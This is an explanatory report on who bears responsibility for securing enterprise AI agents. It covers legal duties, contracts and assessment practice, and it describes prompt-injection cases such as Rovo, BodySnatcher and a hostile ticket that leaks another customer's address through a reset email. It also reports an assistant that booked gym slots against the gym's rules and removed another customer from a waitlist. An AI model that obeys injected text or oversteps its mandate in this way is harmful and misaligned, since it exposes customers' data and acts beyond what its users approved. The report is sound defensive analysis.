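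| Case | What customers could change | What the maker could change | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher | Require a second login step; switch off the example agent | The shared secret, the email-only check and the example agent | Fixed it |
| ServiceNow agents recruiting each other | Separate the agents; turn on supervision | The default settings | Called it intended and revised the documentation |
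| Rovo link | Limit which systems Rovo reaches | How Rovo treats a prompt in a link | Fixed it |
| Rovo document | Limit which systems Rovo reaches | Whether Rovo checks the addresses it opens | Acknowledged the report; no confirmed fix by 8 August |
| MCP local commands | Restrict who can edit the setting; use a sandbox | Whether the kits run any command by default | Called it expected and revised the policy |

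ServiceNow's customers had not required a second login step, but it would be unreasonable to blame them for BodySnatcher. They had no reason to think they needed one, and they could not easily have found out, since ServiceNow blocked them from opening the workflow that ran the agents and hid some of the code behind it. Costello worked out what the workflow did by other means, but he is a specialist and had administrator access to a test system. Customers who can change a setting are responsible for it only if they could reasonably have known why to change it.

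A documented warning can supply that knowledge, but only once the vendor publishes it. A warning also can't excuse every fault. If ServiceNow had documented that all its customers shared one secret, that would not have made the secret any safer.

A more workable test is whether the customer left off a protection that the vendor had documented and would have worked. If so, the customer made a configuration mistake. If the harm happened with the offered protections turned on, the product has a defect. By this test, BodySnatcher and the Rovo link flaw are defects. So is Rovo's web-search switch, if PromptArmor's finding holds, because an administrator who turned web search off would reasonably expect Rovo to stop opening outside addresses. The prompt injection that started the attack may be unavoidable, but the switch could have stopped the data from leaving. Microsoft's customers were in a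 similar position when Copilot summarised emails despite a correctly written rule that should have protected them.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the flaw is an unsafe default, because either the vendor or the customer could have changed the setting. The vendor should bear more of it, since it chooses the default once for thousands of customers and knows what the setting does.

The MCP dispute is harder to classify because "the customer" can mean two parties. LangFlow's developers are customers of the kit and could have protected their settings page, so by this test the mistake was theirs. But a company that installs LangFlow is a customer of those developers, and from that company's perspective the open page is a defect.

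### What each side cannot see

Vendors have a reasonable case for leaving much of this to customers. ServiceNow does not know which of a company's tickets are confidential, and Atlassian cannot tell whether a document came from a colleague or a stranger. The retailer's platform vendor sees a request to reset an account but does not know whether the support worker spoke to the customer that morning. A vendor that blocked every potentially dangerous action would also block work that customers bought the product to do. Makers of general-purpose tools such as MCP know even less about how people will use them.

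This supports leaving decisions about data and purpose to customers, but it is a weak argument for permissive defaults. A vendor that cannot tell whether a customer's data is sensitive has a reason to start with the cautious setting and let customers who know their own data loosen it. Some protections also require no knowledge of the customer. For example, ServiceNow could give each customer a different secret without seeing anyone's tickets.

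Customers reply that they cannot inspect or change the product. ServiceNow's hidden workflow is a strong example. Atlassian offers a paper on Rovo's architecture, but customers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it, according to Atlassian Community, the company's user forum. Even with a detailed description, customers would have to test a switch, as PromptArmor did, to know whether it works as labeled.

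Informal sources can make this worse. In April 2026 a contributor to the Atlassian Community forum wrote in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* that hidden instructions in a file could not trick Rovo into ignoring its safety rules, because Rovo treats malicious text as data and users' content cannot override its main instructions. PromptArmor reported a working attack the following month. The contributor was a volunteer "community champion" who recommended a support ticket to anyone who needed a formal answer, so a company that relied on the post could not have held Atlassian to it.

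The customers' case is weaker when the software is open source. The retailer can read the code of its database connector, change it and run its own version. It may have no one able to do this, but it cannot complain that a vendor prevented it.

### What a contract can shift

Whether the retailer or a supplier pays depends mainly on their contract, within legal limits. A statement to a journalist or a project's security policy does not settle it. The contract terms that matter most are indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from particular kinds of claim. A liability cap is the most that one side can owe the other, and software contracts often tie it to the fees for the past 12 months.

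Suppose the retailer pays its platform vendor $60,000 a year, and a flaw in the ticketing connector leads to a leak that costs the retailer $900,000. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most $60,000, or about 7% of its loss, even if the vendor admits that the flaw was entirely its fault. A separate data-breach cap of five times the annual fees would raise the maximum to $300,000, or a third of the loss. An indemnity that covers only copyright or patent infringement claims would not help with a leak.

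The cap matters only for losses that the contract lets the retailer claim. If the contract excluded third-party connectors, the retailer would bear any loss from its open-source database connector. Similarly, according to an article on Atlassian Community, customers "own that security surface" when they build agents that call outside AI services or add third-party tools that have their own AI. This is one contributor's view, not a term of Atlassian's contract, but the retailer should check whether its own contract contains a similar term. The article's advice to review each connector like a new supplier applies either way.

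A clause on agent actions can matter even more. If the contract treats everything an agent does under a user's account as the customer's own act, the stranger's reset in ticket 4821 is legally the support worker's, even though the model took the address from the ticket. The retailer could ask for an exception where the agent did something its user had not requested. The vendor will probably resist, because it cannot see what the worker intended. A log of both the worker's request and the agent's action would at least give the two sides evidence to argue from.

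If a contract excludes customer configuration from the vendor's responsibility, whether a flaw counts as a defect or as configuration affects who pays. A vendor in ServiceNow's position could argue that a customer harmed by the default settings had misconfigured the product by leaving them unchanged. The retailer can prevent that argument by adding a sentence to the contract that counts any setting the retailer has never changed as part of the vendor's product.

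The retailer can also ask for terms that apply before anyone suffers a loss. The vendor could promise to notify the retailer of a flaw within a set number of days, allow security tests of the hosted connector, and answer reports by a deadline. PromptArmor, for example, waited 74 days without a substantive reply. If the vendor dismisses a report as intended behaviour, the useful right is to have the feature switched off or to leave the contract without a penalty.

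A mid-sized retailer may get few of these terms from a large vendor, but it can consider the vendor's liability cap when choosing which systems to connect. If a leak of the whole customer table would cost $900,000 and the vendor's liability is capped at $60,000, the retailer carries nearly all of the risk. In that case, a connector that returns one customer's sign-in status at a time may be worth more to the retailer than a better indemnity.

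## What do law and official guidance require of each party?

The retailer and its supplier can agree by contract which of them pays for a leak, but the contract cannot remove either company's legal duties. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are binding, and authorities can fine companies that break them. Most of what governments published about agents in 2026 is guidance. Nobody can fine the retailer merely for ignoring guidance, but a regulator or court may consult it when judging whether the retailer took reasonable care.

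### Who is the controller?

Suppose the retailer sells to customers in the EU and the UK. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a customer's ticket and her sign-in history. A controller decides why and how to use such data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The UK kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU.

The roles depend on what each party does with the data. A company should start by asking what role each outside service would have if employees did the same work without an agent, according to AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority. Applied to the helpdesk agent, that approach gives roughly this result:

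| Party | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Controller | It decides why the agent uses customer records |
| The agent platform's vendor | Processor | It runs the agent and the ticketing connector for the retailer |
| The model provider | Sub-processor, meaning a processor that another processor engages | It receives ticket text and query results from the vendor |
| The open-source project behind the database connector | None | It publishes code and never receives the data |
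| Support staff | None of their own | They act under the retailer's authority |

The GDPR places no duties on the open-source project, even if its code is poor. The regulation only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. The retailer runs the connector, so it has to find and fix any weakness that exposes customers' data.

An outside company can be a controller rather than a processor. In AEPD's example, a hospital's agent sends details of a patient's treatment to an insurer, which is a second controller because it uses the details for its own purposes. A processor can also become a controller. If the platform vendor used the retailer's tickets to train its own model without instructions to do so, it would be the controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

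A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract with each of them. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions and may not engage a sub-processor without authorization. If the retailer gave general authorization in advance, the vendor must still announce any change of sub-processor and let the retailer object. The retailer therefore has a legal right to learn that the vendor is switching to another model provider, but not that the same provider has released a new version, even though the new version may respond differently to hostile text.

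The AEPD also expects controllers to document where the data goes and what role each recipient has. If the agent could seriously affect people, the controller should check more than the paperwork, for example by running tests and studying incidents other customers have reported.

The ICO, which enforces UK data-protection law, says one of the new risks of agents is that these roles are difficult to assign along the supply chain. It adds that organisations remain responsible for the compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's January report as saying that an agent's involvement does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility for data processing". Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that the report is not formal guidance. The report shows the regulator's thinking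 but adds no legal requirements.

### Copying a customer's record into a ticket

The retailer may break the GDPR even if its helpdesk agent passes every permission check. This could happen if the agent finds out why a customer cannot sign in and, for completeness, also copies her address, recent orders and sign-in locations into the ticket.

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways that are incompatible with them. The retailer recorded sign-in events partly to solve sign-in problems, so reading them is fine. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as how closely it relates to the original purpose and what the consequences would be for the customer. When an agent can do many different tasks, companies are tempted to describe its purpose vaguely, but the ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover any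 open-ended task. "Resolving customers' support requests" is probably specific enough, but "assisting staff" is not.

Data minimisation requires the retailer to use only the personal data it needs for that purpose. The address and orders do not help to explain a lockout, so copying them is hard to justify, even though the support worker may read both. AEPD illustrates the rule with the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. A person or an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one employee. A database connector that returns only the reason for a lockout follows the second approach. DIGIT reports that the ICO has also listed unnecessary database connections among the things that could increase risk.

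An agent might store past complaints in its memory so that it can handle similar ones better. AEPD also asks controllers to consider whether those records need to identify the customers who complained, because if they do, the agent could reveal one customer's details while helping another.

The GDPR's third relevant rule, security of processing, requires both controllers and processors to take measures appropriate to the risk. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on this rule in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. After a successful prompt injection, the retailer would have to show why it gave the agent its permissions and how it tested them. Its case would be weak if its only protection was an instruction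 to the model, because so much is publicly known about prompt injection.

AEPD recommends the Rule of 2 as a minimum standard. The rule began in browser security, and others adapted it to AI agents. Under the rule, an agent should not combine all three of the following without human supervision: input that the company does not control, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third condition covers any automatic action, so it also applies to an agent that could delete records or reset an account. The retailer's agent meets all three conditions if it resets accounts without asking anyone. Following the rule does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR, and AEPD describes it as a starting point focused on cybersecurity.

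A few agents also make decisions that the GDPR restricts. People generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large refund or closing an account for suspected fraud might have such effects, though resetting a password normally will not. If a worker clicks "approve" without looking, that click would be poor evidence that a human made the decision.

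If the retailer's handling breaks the GDPR and harms a customer, she can claim compensation from the retailer. She can also claim from the platform vendor if it broke its own duties or ignored the retailer's instructions. When both are responsible for the same damage, either may have to pay her in full and can then recover the other's share. She does not have to work out which component failed, and a liability cap in the contract between the two companies does not limit what she can claim.

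### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act uses different roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its staff can be both, because internal use counts as putting a system into use. The retailer is clearly a deployer. It may also be the provider of the helpdesk agent, because its developers configured the agent and wrote one of the connectors, but the vendor could equally claim that role for the underlying product.

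That uncertainty has little effect unless the agent is "high-risk". The Act applies this label to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and to AI for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, managing workers and assessing people's creditworthiness. The list does not include answering support requests or resetting customers' accounts, so many helpdesk agents will not be high-risk.

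A deployer takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial change to such a system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could happen easily with an agent. Suppose the support manager starts asking the helpdesk agent to score employees by how they handle tickets, and uses the scores to decide on promotions. The agent now helps to manage workers, even though nobody has changed any code. The retailer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, and the platform vendor could refuse to help with compliance if it had clearly ruled out such uses. It is less certain whether a single request from a manager would be enough.

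The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties most likely to affect a workplace agent are these:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model and give information to companies that build on it | Model provider | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |
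| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Design a high-risk system to withstand errors and attacks | Provider | From the postponed dates |
| Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and keep its logs for at least six months | Deployer | From the postponed dates |
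| Tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace | Deployer that employs them | From the postponed dates |
| Agree in writing on the information and technical access that compliance requires | Provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components | From the postponed dates |

The Act comes closest to regulating connectors with the written agreement in the last row. If the agent were high-risk, that agreement would cover the vendor's ticketing connector but not the database connector, which is free and open-source, because the Act exempts suppliers of such tools. The Act does not determine who must secure the connectors of an ordinary helpdesk agent.

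The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to companies that make connectors. From 11 December 2027, makers of software products sold in the EU will have to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The law largely leaves out open-source software that people develop outside commercial activity, so it too would do little about the retailer's database connector.

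### A bank with the same agent

Financial companies have stricter rules. A bank in the EU that connects the same platform to customer accounts in the same way must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers access to computer systems and the use of outside technology suppliers. DORA's rules apply to whatever systems a bank uses, including agents, although it does not mention them.

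DORA requires the bank to limit access to what approved functions need. The accompanying detailed rules require banks to apply least privilege, restrict shared accounts as far as possible, and ensure that users can always be identified for what they do. A database connector that signs in as "helpdesk" for every employee fits these rules badly, because the database log would not show which employee made a query. The bank might argue that a shared account was unavoidable if the connector supported nothing else, provided that another log reliably linked each query to an employee. That argument would fail if the connector supported delegated access and the bank had not turned it on.

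The bank must also review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. An agent's permissions belong in that review. This would catch some of the permissions that build up when an agent platform keeps requesting tokens with more scopes.

A bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations, so it cannot excuse a failure to its supervisor by blaming the platform vendor for an unsafe default. DORA also requires contracts to cover matters like where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data, and what help it gives after an incident. For critical or important functions, the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A bank cannot lawfully contract with a vendor that refuses the required terms. The retailer has to bargain for most of them, and a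 large vendor may refuse.

The bank has no supplier to hold to a contract for the open-source connector, so it would have to treat the connector as part of its own system. The detailed rules require banks to track the open-source libraries, including their versions and available updates, in services that support critical or important functions. The retailer would be wise to do the same, but no comparable rule explicitly requires it.

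### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an automated assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it replied that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. This contradicted another page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused to pay.

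Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the customer should have checked another page of the website. Air Canada had to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

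The tribunal held an organisation responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The ruling is narrow and does not bind other courts. The chatbot had only given wrong information, not leaked data or changed a record, and the tribunal did not have to consider whether a supplier shared the blame. If the helpdesk agent wrongly promised a customer a refund, the retailer could face a similar argument.

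In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, because they had allegedly handed it part of the hiring decision. The court had not yet decided whether Workday discriminated. A software supplier may therefore be directly liable when its product performs a task for a customer, at least under US discrimination law.

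In March 2026, another federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop its browser agent from using customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not, and the judge found that Amazon was likely to win on that basis. An appeals court paused the order the same month. The dispute is still relevant to enterprise agents because they also sign in to other companies' systems. If the retailer's agent uses an employee's login on a courier's website, the employee's consent may not be enough to make that access lawful.

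None of these cases involved a company's agent that followed instructions hidden in a ticket. A court hearing such a case would have to draw on more general rules about contracts, negligence and data protection.

### What security agencies advise

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It is not binding. The agencies divide their advice by stage and name the main audience for each:

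| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Restrict agents to an approved list of tools and tool versions |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | State in policy who owns the risk; expand the agent's access in stages |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Decide which actions need human approval; check authorization for each request |

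The retailer is an operator, and it is also a developer because it wrote the reset connector and assembled the agent. If it read only the advice for operators, it would miss the recommendation, listed under development, to verify third-party components and keep a register of them. That recommendation is relevant to the retailer because it chose and installed the open-source database connector.

One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the helpdesk agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks made at startup. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions and reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies attribute the damage to the organisation's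 design choices and do not discuss what the component's maker should have done differently.

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that reads customers' addresses and resets accounts. But the agencies also describe how to supervise high-impact actions, so they seem to expect that some organisations will let agents take them. The retailer could reasonably follow this guidance by starting with an agent that explains lockouts and leaves resets to staff, then adding resets with human approval once testing has gone well.

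Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists "tooling providers", including those that supply MCP connections, as a separate group in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The other groups are model developers, providers of agent systems, deploying organisations and users. IMDA still addresses its advice to the deploying organisation, which remains accountable for what its agents do. It says the organisation should check whether an outside product offers keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the product lacks them, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or narrowing the agent's job, for example by denying it access to sensitive data.

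IMDA also recommends that users not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A shared service account with access to all 40 of the retailer's tables would go against this advice. The regulator updated the framework on 20 May after receiving feedback from more than 60 organisations, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes additions on third-party agents and on automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a system too much because it usually works. Both versions of the framework are voluntary.

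The UK government's voluntary 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI comes closest to recognising data owners. It has a separate role for "data custodians", who control permissions for the data an AI system uses. At the retailer, this role would fall to the customer-records team and the support department.

In January, the US agency NIST (2026) asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents create new threats and that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting. It summarises respondents' opinions, so it assigns no duties. Amazon and Microsoft were among the many respondents who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI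 Filings March 2026* (2026). This would suit both companies, which already have products and compliance programmes built around those frameworks. But the six security agencies, which have no products to sell, also want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes.

NIST's new initiative on agent standards may still affect the retailer. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative could influence what buyers demand from vendors and what supervisors expect in regulated industries. A voluntary standard becomes binding on a vendor once a customer writes it into a contract.

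### When does an agent's mistake count as an incident?

The standard US definition of a security incident refers to events "without lawful authority". Anthropic argued to NIST that this definition can exclude harm done by an agent acting within its permissions. All seven examples in NIST's guide to handling incidents begin with an attacker, and NIST's guidance on misuse does not cover accidental harm. A 2024 draft on generative AI mentioned systems with misaligned goals, but NIST removed the reference from the final version. Anthropic wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for these failures, but concedes that no definition could settle every case in advance.

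Anthropic is right about the examples, but its argument relies on only half of the definition of an incident. Under the US statute from which NIST took the definition, a violation of law, security policy or an acceptable-use policy can also be an incident. An agent with valid permissions can still break a policy, so the gap depends partly on which policies the company has written. If the retailer has a rule against sending account details to an address that is not on file, a reset link sent to the wrong person is an incident. If no policy covers an agent working out salaries from documents it is allowed to read, the second half of the definition doesn't apply.

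GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an everyday case from Australia in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this way of getting a place, and the assistant could not undo what it had done. The early booking broke the gym's rules, so the gym could call it an incident under the wider definition, even though nobody meant to attack its system.

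The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach may apply even when a security team sees no attack. It includes breaches of security that lead to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If the helpdesk agent posts one customer's address in another customer's ticket, the retailer probably has a breach. The retailer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the platform vendor notices first, it must tell the retailer without undue delay.

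The retailer can prepare for this by writing down what the agent must never do with customer data and telling support staff to report any violation. Otherwise, the worker who notices the misplaced address may delete the note without telling the people who have to decide whether to notify the regulator.

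## Who should assess a particular agent, and what must the assessment cover?

After a leak, the retailer may have to show a regulator why it gave the helpdesk agent its permissions and how it tested them. The tester, who must do this work before the agent goes live, could be the application owner, the team that runs the agent platform, the central security team or an independent assessor, either an outside firm or colleagues with no stake in the project.

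### The case for and against each assessor

The application owner, the manager of support systems, knows the work best. She can say which tools her staff would not miss and why a reset to a new email address is suspicious. But she asked for the agent and has probably promised it by a certain date, so she has reasons to judge it ready. She may also know little about how an attacker would approach it.

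The platform team is part of the retailer's IT department and deals with every agent in the company, so it can notice when a second agent starts using a connector with a known weakness. But it knows less about customers and their accounts, and it would be judging settings it chose itself.

The central security team knows how to attack a system and has no launch date to meet, but it often joins late. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, writes that questions about AI security tend to go to machine-learning or data-science teams, which can evaluate a model but may lack the position or budget to secure its connections. Security and platform engineers often join only once the agent is live. RK offers no survey to support this. Capacity is also a problem, because employees who wait months for a review will look for ways around it.

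An independent assessor's report is the most credible to outsiders. But an outside firm has to learn the business first, charges for each visit, and describes the agent only as it was during the visit. Even an honest assessor can produce a flattering report if the application owner decides what to include.

### Who does this work today?

Nobody seems to have directly measured which team assesses an agent before it goes live. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) gathers survey figures on responsibility for agents, but none of them cover this.

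Survey figures suggest that many companies would struggle to say who should have assessed a particular agent. In February 2026 Arkose Labs, a security vendor, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders, and only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. A Cloud Security Alliance note reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents and that 68% cannot reliably distinguish agents from people in their logs. The note pools vendor-sponsored surveys, and the Alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

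IANS and Artico Search surveyed a larger sample of 662 chief information security officers, but did not ask about AI. They found that 64% report to IT leadership. In such a company, a security team that criticises the agent platform may be criticising its own boss's system, so being called a security team does not make it independent.

### How NIST separates the roles

The retailer does not have to give the whole job to one team. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides it among several people. US federal agencies must follow the framework, and companies may adopt it. It predates agents, but its main roles fit the helpdesk case well:

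| NIST role | Task | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Prepares the system for assessment and fixes the faults | The application owner |
| Information owner | Sets the rules for using particular data | The customer-records team and the support department |
| Common control provider | Runs, assesses and monitors safeguards that several systems share | The IT department, for the agent platform |
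| Control assessor | Tests whether the controls work | The security team or an outside firm |
| Authorizing official | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The director of customer service |

The authorizing official is a senior person who usually controls the budget or answers for the business the system supports. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lets this official delegate most tasks to a representative, but not the acceptance of risk. At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer has this role. The retailer would do better to choose its director of customer service than its IT director, who would be accepting risks that his own department's platform created.

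The authorizing official also decides how independent the assessor must be. NIST rates systems as low, moderate or high impact by the harm a failure could do, and a system gets the highest rating of any information in it. NIST calls for an independent assessor for moderate- and high-impact systems, but a low-impact system may be assessed by its own security officer. An agent that reads home addresses and resets accounts is probably at least moderate impact. The retailer's security team could still assess it if the team did not build or run the controls it is testing. If the team wrote the gateway's policy, somebody else should test the gateway.

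### Assessing the platform once

Suppose a full assessment covers 60 controls, and the agent platform supplies 40 of them, such as employee login, token storage and logging. Fully assessing ten agents means checking 600 controls. If the retailer assesses the platform once and then checks only the remaining 20 controls for each agent, it makes 40 + 10 × 20 = 240 checks. With *n* agents and *c* shared controls, the retailer saves (*n* − 1)*c* checks. But a mistake in a shared control affects all ten agents, so the platform deserves the most careful assessment.

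NIST calls the platform's safeguards common controls, and an agent that relies on them inherits them. Assessors of an individual system "do not assess inherited controls". Some controls are hybrid, with one part supplied by the platform and the other by the application. For human approval, the platform's assessor checks that the software can pause before a call, and the agent's assessor checks that somebody has turned the pause on for the reset tool.

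The University of Birmingham plans to build all its agents on one platform, NebulaOne, with access controls at every layer and a log of tool use. The university's claim that filtering a connector's inputs and outputs can prevent prompt injection is too optimistic, since filters reduced successful attacks in Anthropic's tests but did not eliminate them. An application owner there could reasonably rely on the platform's log, but should still assess the agent's protection against prompt injection.

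An inherited control may also do less than its name suggests. If PromptArmor's finding about Rovo is right, administrators who relied on the web-search switch had less protection than they thought. NIST expects system owners to decide whether each shared control suits their system and to add their own where it falls short. The NIST control in CSF Tools' *CA-6* also requires the authorizing official to accept the inherited controls before the system starts operating. The director of customer service would therefore be accepting weaknesses in both the platform and the agent.

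A company that runs identical agents in several places can use one assessment for the common version, under what NIST calls a type authorization. A manager at each site then accepts the risk of using it there. This would suit a retailer with the same helpdesk agent in three countries. It would no longer suit the retailer if one country connected its agent to payment records, because the agents would no longer be identical.

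### What organisations require in practice

Pinterest's published policy for connectors says that every MCP server, except for one-off experiments, "must be tied to an owning team" and appear in an internal registry. Before production use, a server needs approval from security, legal and privacy reviewers, and sometimes a generative-AI review. The reviews also determine which groups of employees may use the server.

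The registry helps to enforce the policy. According to ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem*, only registered servers count as approved for production, and agents' software can check in the registry whether a given user may use a server. The reviews have not prevented wide use. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) quotes 66,000 calls a month by 844 users and a saving of 7,000 hours. It dates these figures to January 2025, two months after MCP's release, which may be a misprint for 2026. The saving, about six minutes per call, is based on estimates by the servers' owners. These figures do not show how many connectors the reviewers rejected or whether the reviews prevented any leaks.

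Pinterest's rule covers connectors one at a time. The retailer's ticketing and database connectors might each pass a separate review, even though an agent that uses both can leak customer data. The exception for experiments is also risky, because an experiment on live customer records can leak as much data as a finished product.

Universities have published policies that assign the decision in different ways:

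- Michigan State University disables outside connectors in its ChatGPT workspace by default, according to ManageEngine. Anyone who wants one, such as Google Drive, must apply to the IT department, which reviews the request for data security and compliance with policy.
- University of Waterloo's *Safeguards for working with AI tools* requires approval from an "Information Steward", much like a data owner, and an information risk assessment before anyone processes even public data in an AI tool.
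- Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* require a contract, a review by the privacy office and a consultation with information security before staff share moderate- or high-risk data with a tool.

The University of Central Florida (UCF) publishes a table of AI products and the kinds of data each may handle, but warns that a listing does not "by itself, authorize the use" of a product. Users must check that their purpose and data fit. Leaving this check to users is reasonable for a writing assistant, but it works less well for an agent with connectors, because an ordinary user cannot find out which account a connector uses.

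### Tools, identities and data owners

Suppose the manager of support systems now wants to turn on the helpdesk agent, with a worker approving each reset. She starts by listing every tool and store the agent can reach, which she should take from what the connectors return to the platform because a product brochure may be out of date. The platform team then makes a test call through each connector and checks the target system's log to see which identity that system received.

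| Connector | Tools | What it can reach | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing | Read or search tickets; add an internal note; post a reply | All support tickets | The worker's |
| Database | Run a query | All 40 tables | The shared account "helpdesk" |
| Account resets | Send a reset email with a short message | Customer accounts | The agent's own |

The list already shows that the agent's account has more access than it needs. The account can read 40 tables, but the agent needs only two to explain a lockout. The database administrator should replace that account before anyone tests the model.

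The manager then takes the corrected list to the data owners. The customer-records team might agree to share profiles and sign-in events but withhold the location of each sign-in. The support department might let the agent draft replies but not send them. The manager records these conditions, who agreed to them and when. Under NIST's guidance, information owners remain responsible for the rules on their data even after they share it, so the customer-records team should expect to hear about later changes. The retailer also has to decide who settles disagreements, because otherwise the manager might treat an unanswered email as consent.

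### Tracing the paths out

The security team next looks for ways to meet all three conditions for data theft, which Errico and colleagues treat as a path from one system to another. One system can fill more than one place on the path. For the helpdesk agent as the manager first listed it, the team might find:

- **Hostile text:** tickets, and profile fields that customers fill in themselves, such as their names.
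- **Private data:** the customer database, and other customers' tickets.
- **Ways out:** replies to customers, and the message in a reset email.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. An email connector would add a third way out and raise the total to 12, so adding one tool can require more than one new test.

The paths through the reset email are easy to miss. The retailer's gateway allows reset emails only to the address on file, which stops a stranger. But an attacker who is also a customer could file a ticket that makes the agent write another customer's address into the message of the attacker's own reset email, and the gateway would let it through. Replacing the message with fixed text closes all four paths that end in the reset email. The other four end in replies, and if staff have to send those themselves, blocking these paths depends on a worker noticing something odd.

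The team should also list actions that would do damage without any data leaving, such as resetting hundreds of accounts in an hour.

### Testing with planted instructions

The security team should run its tests on a copy of the system with invented customers and test the controls separately from the model. To test a control, a tester sends the call that a manipulated model would make, such as a reset to an address that is not on file, and checks that the gateway refuses it. This test doesn't involve the model, so the result remains useful when the model changes.

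The team tests the model by planting harmless instructions in tickets and profile fields. One instruction might be to copy an invented customer's address into a reply. The team then searches replies, notes and emails for that address.

Even if an agent ignores the malicious instructions in all *n* trials, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 5% after 60 clean trials and 1% after 300. These limits hold only if the trials are independent and real attackers write tickets like the testers' own. The director should therefore give more weight to whether the controls held when the testers assumed the model had failed than to a clean result.

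### Revocation, shutdown and the remaining risk

To test revocation, the team removes a test worker's access to tickets, then keeps asking the agent for a ticket as that worker until the request fails. If the connector searches a copied index, this could take days. The team should compare the measured delay with the one the support department agreed to.

CoSAI calls for people to be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. To test this, the team stops the agent in the middle of a task and checks that no pending reset goes through afterwards. Stopping the software does not cancel the agent's database password, so the team has to test cancelling it separately. The team should also find out whether anybody on duty at the weekend knows how to stop the agent and cancel its password.

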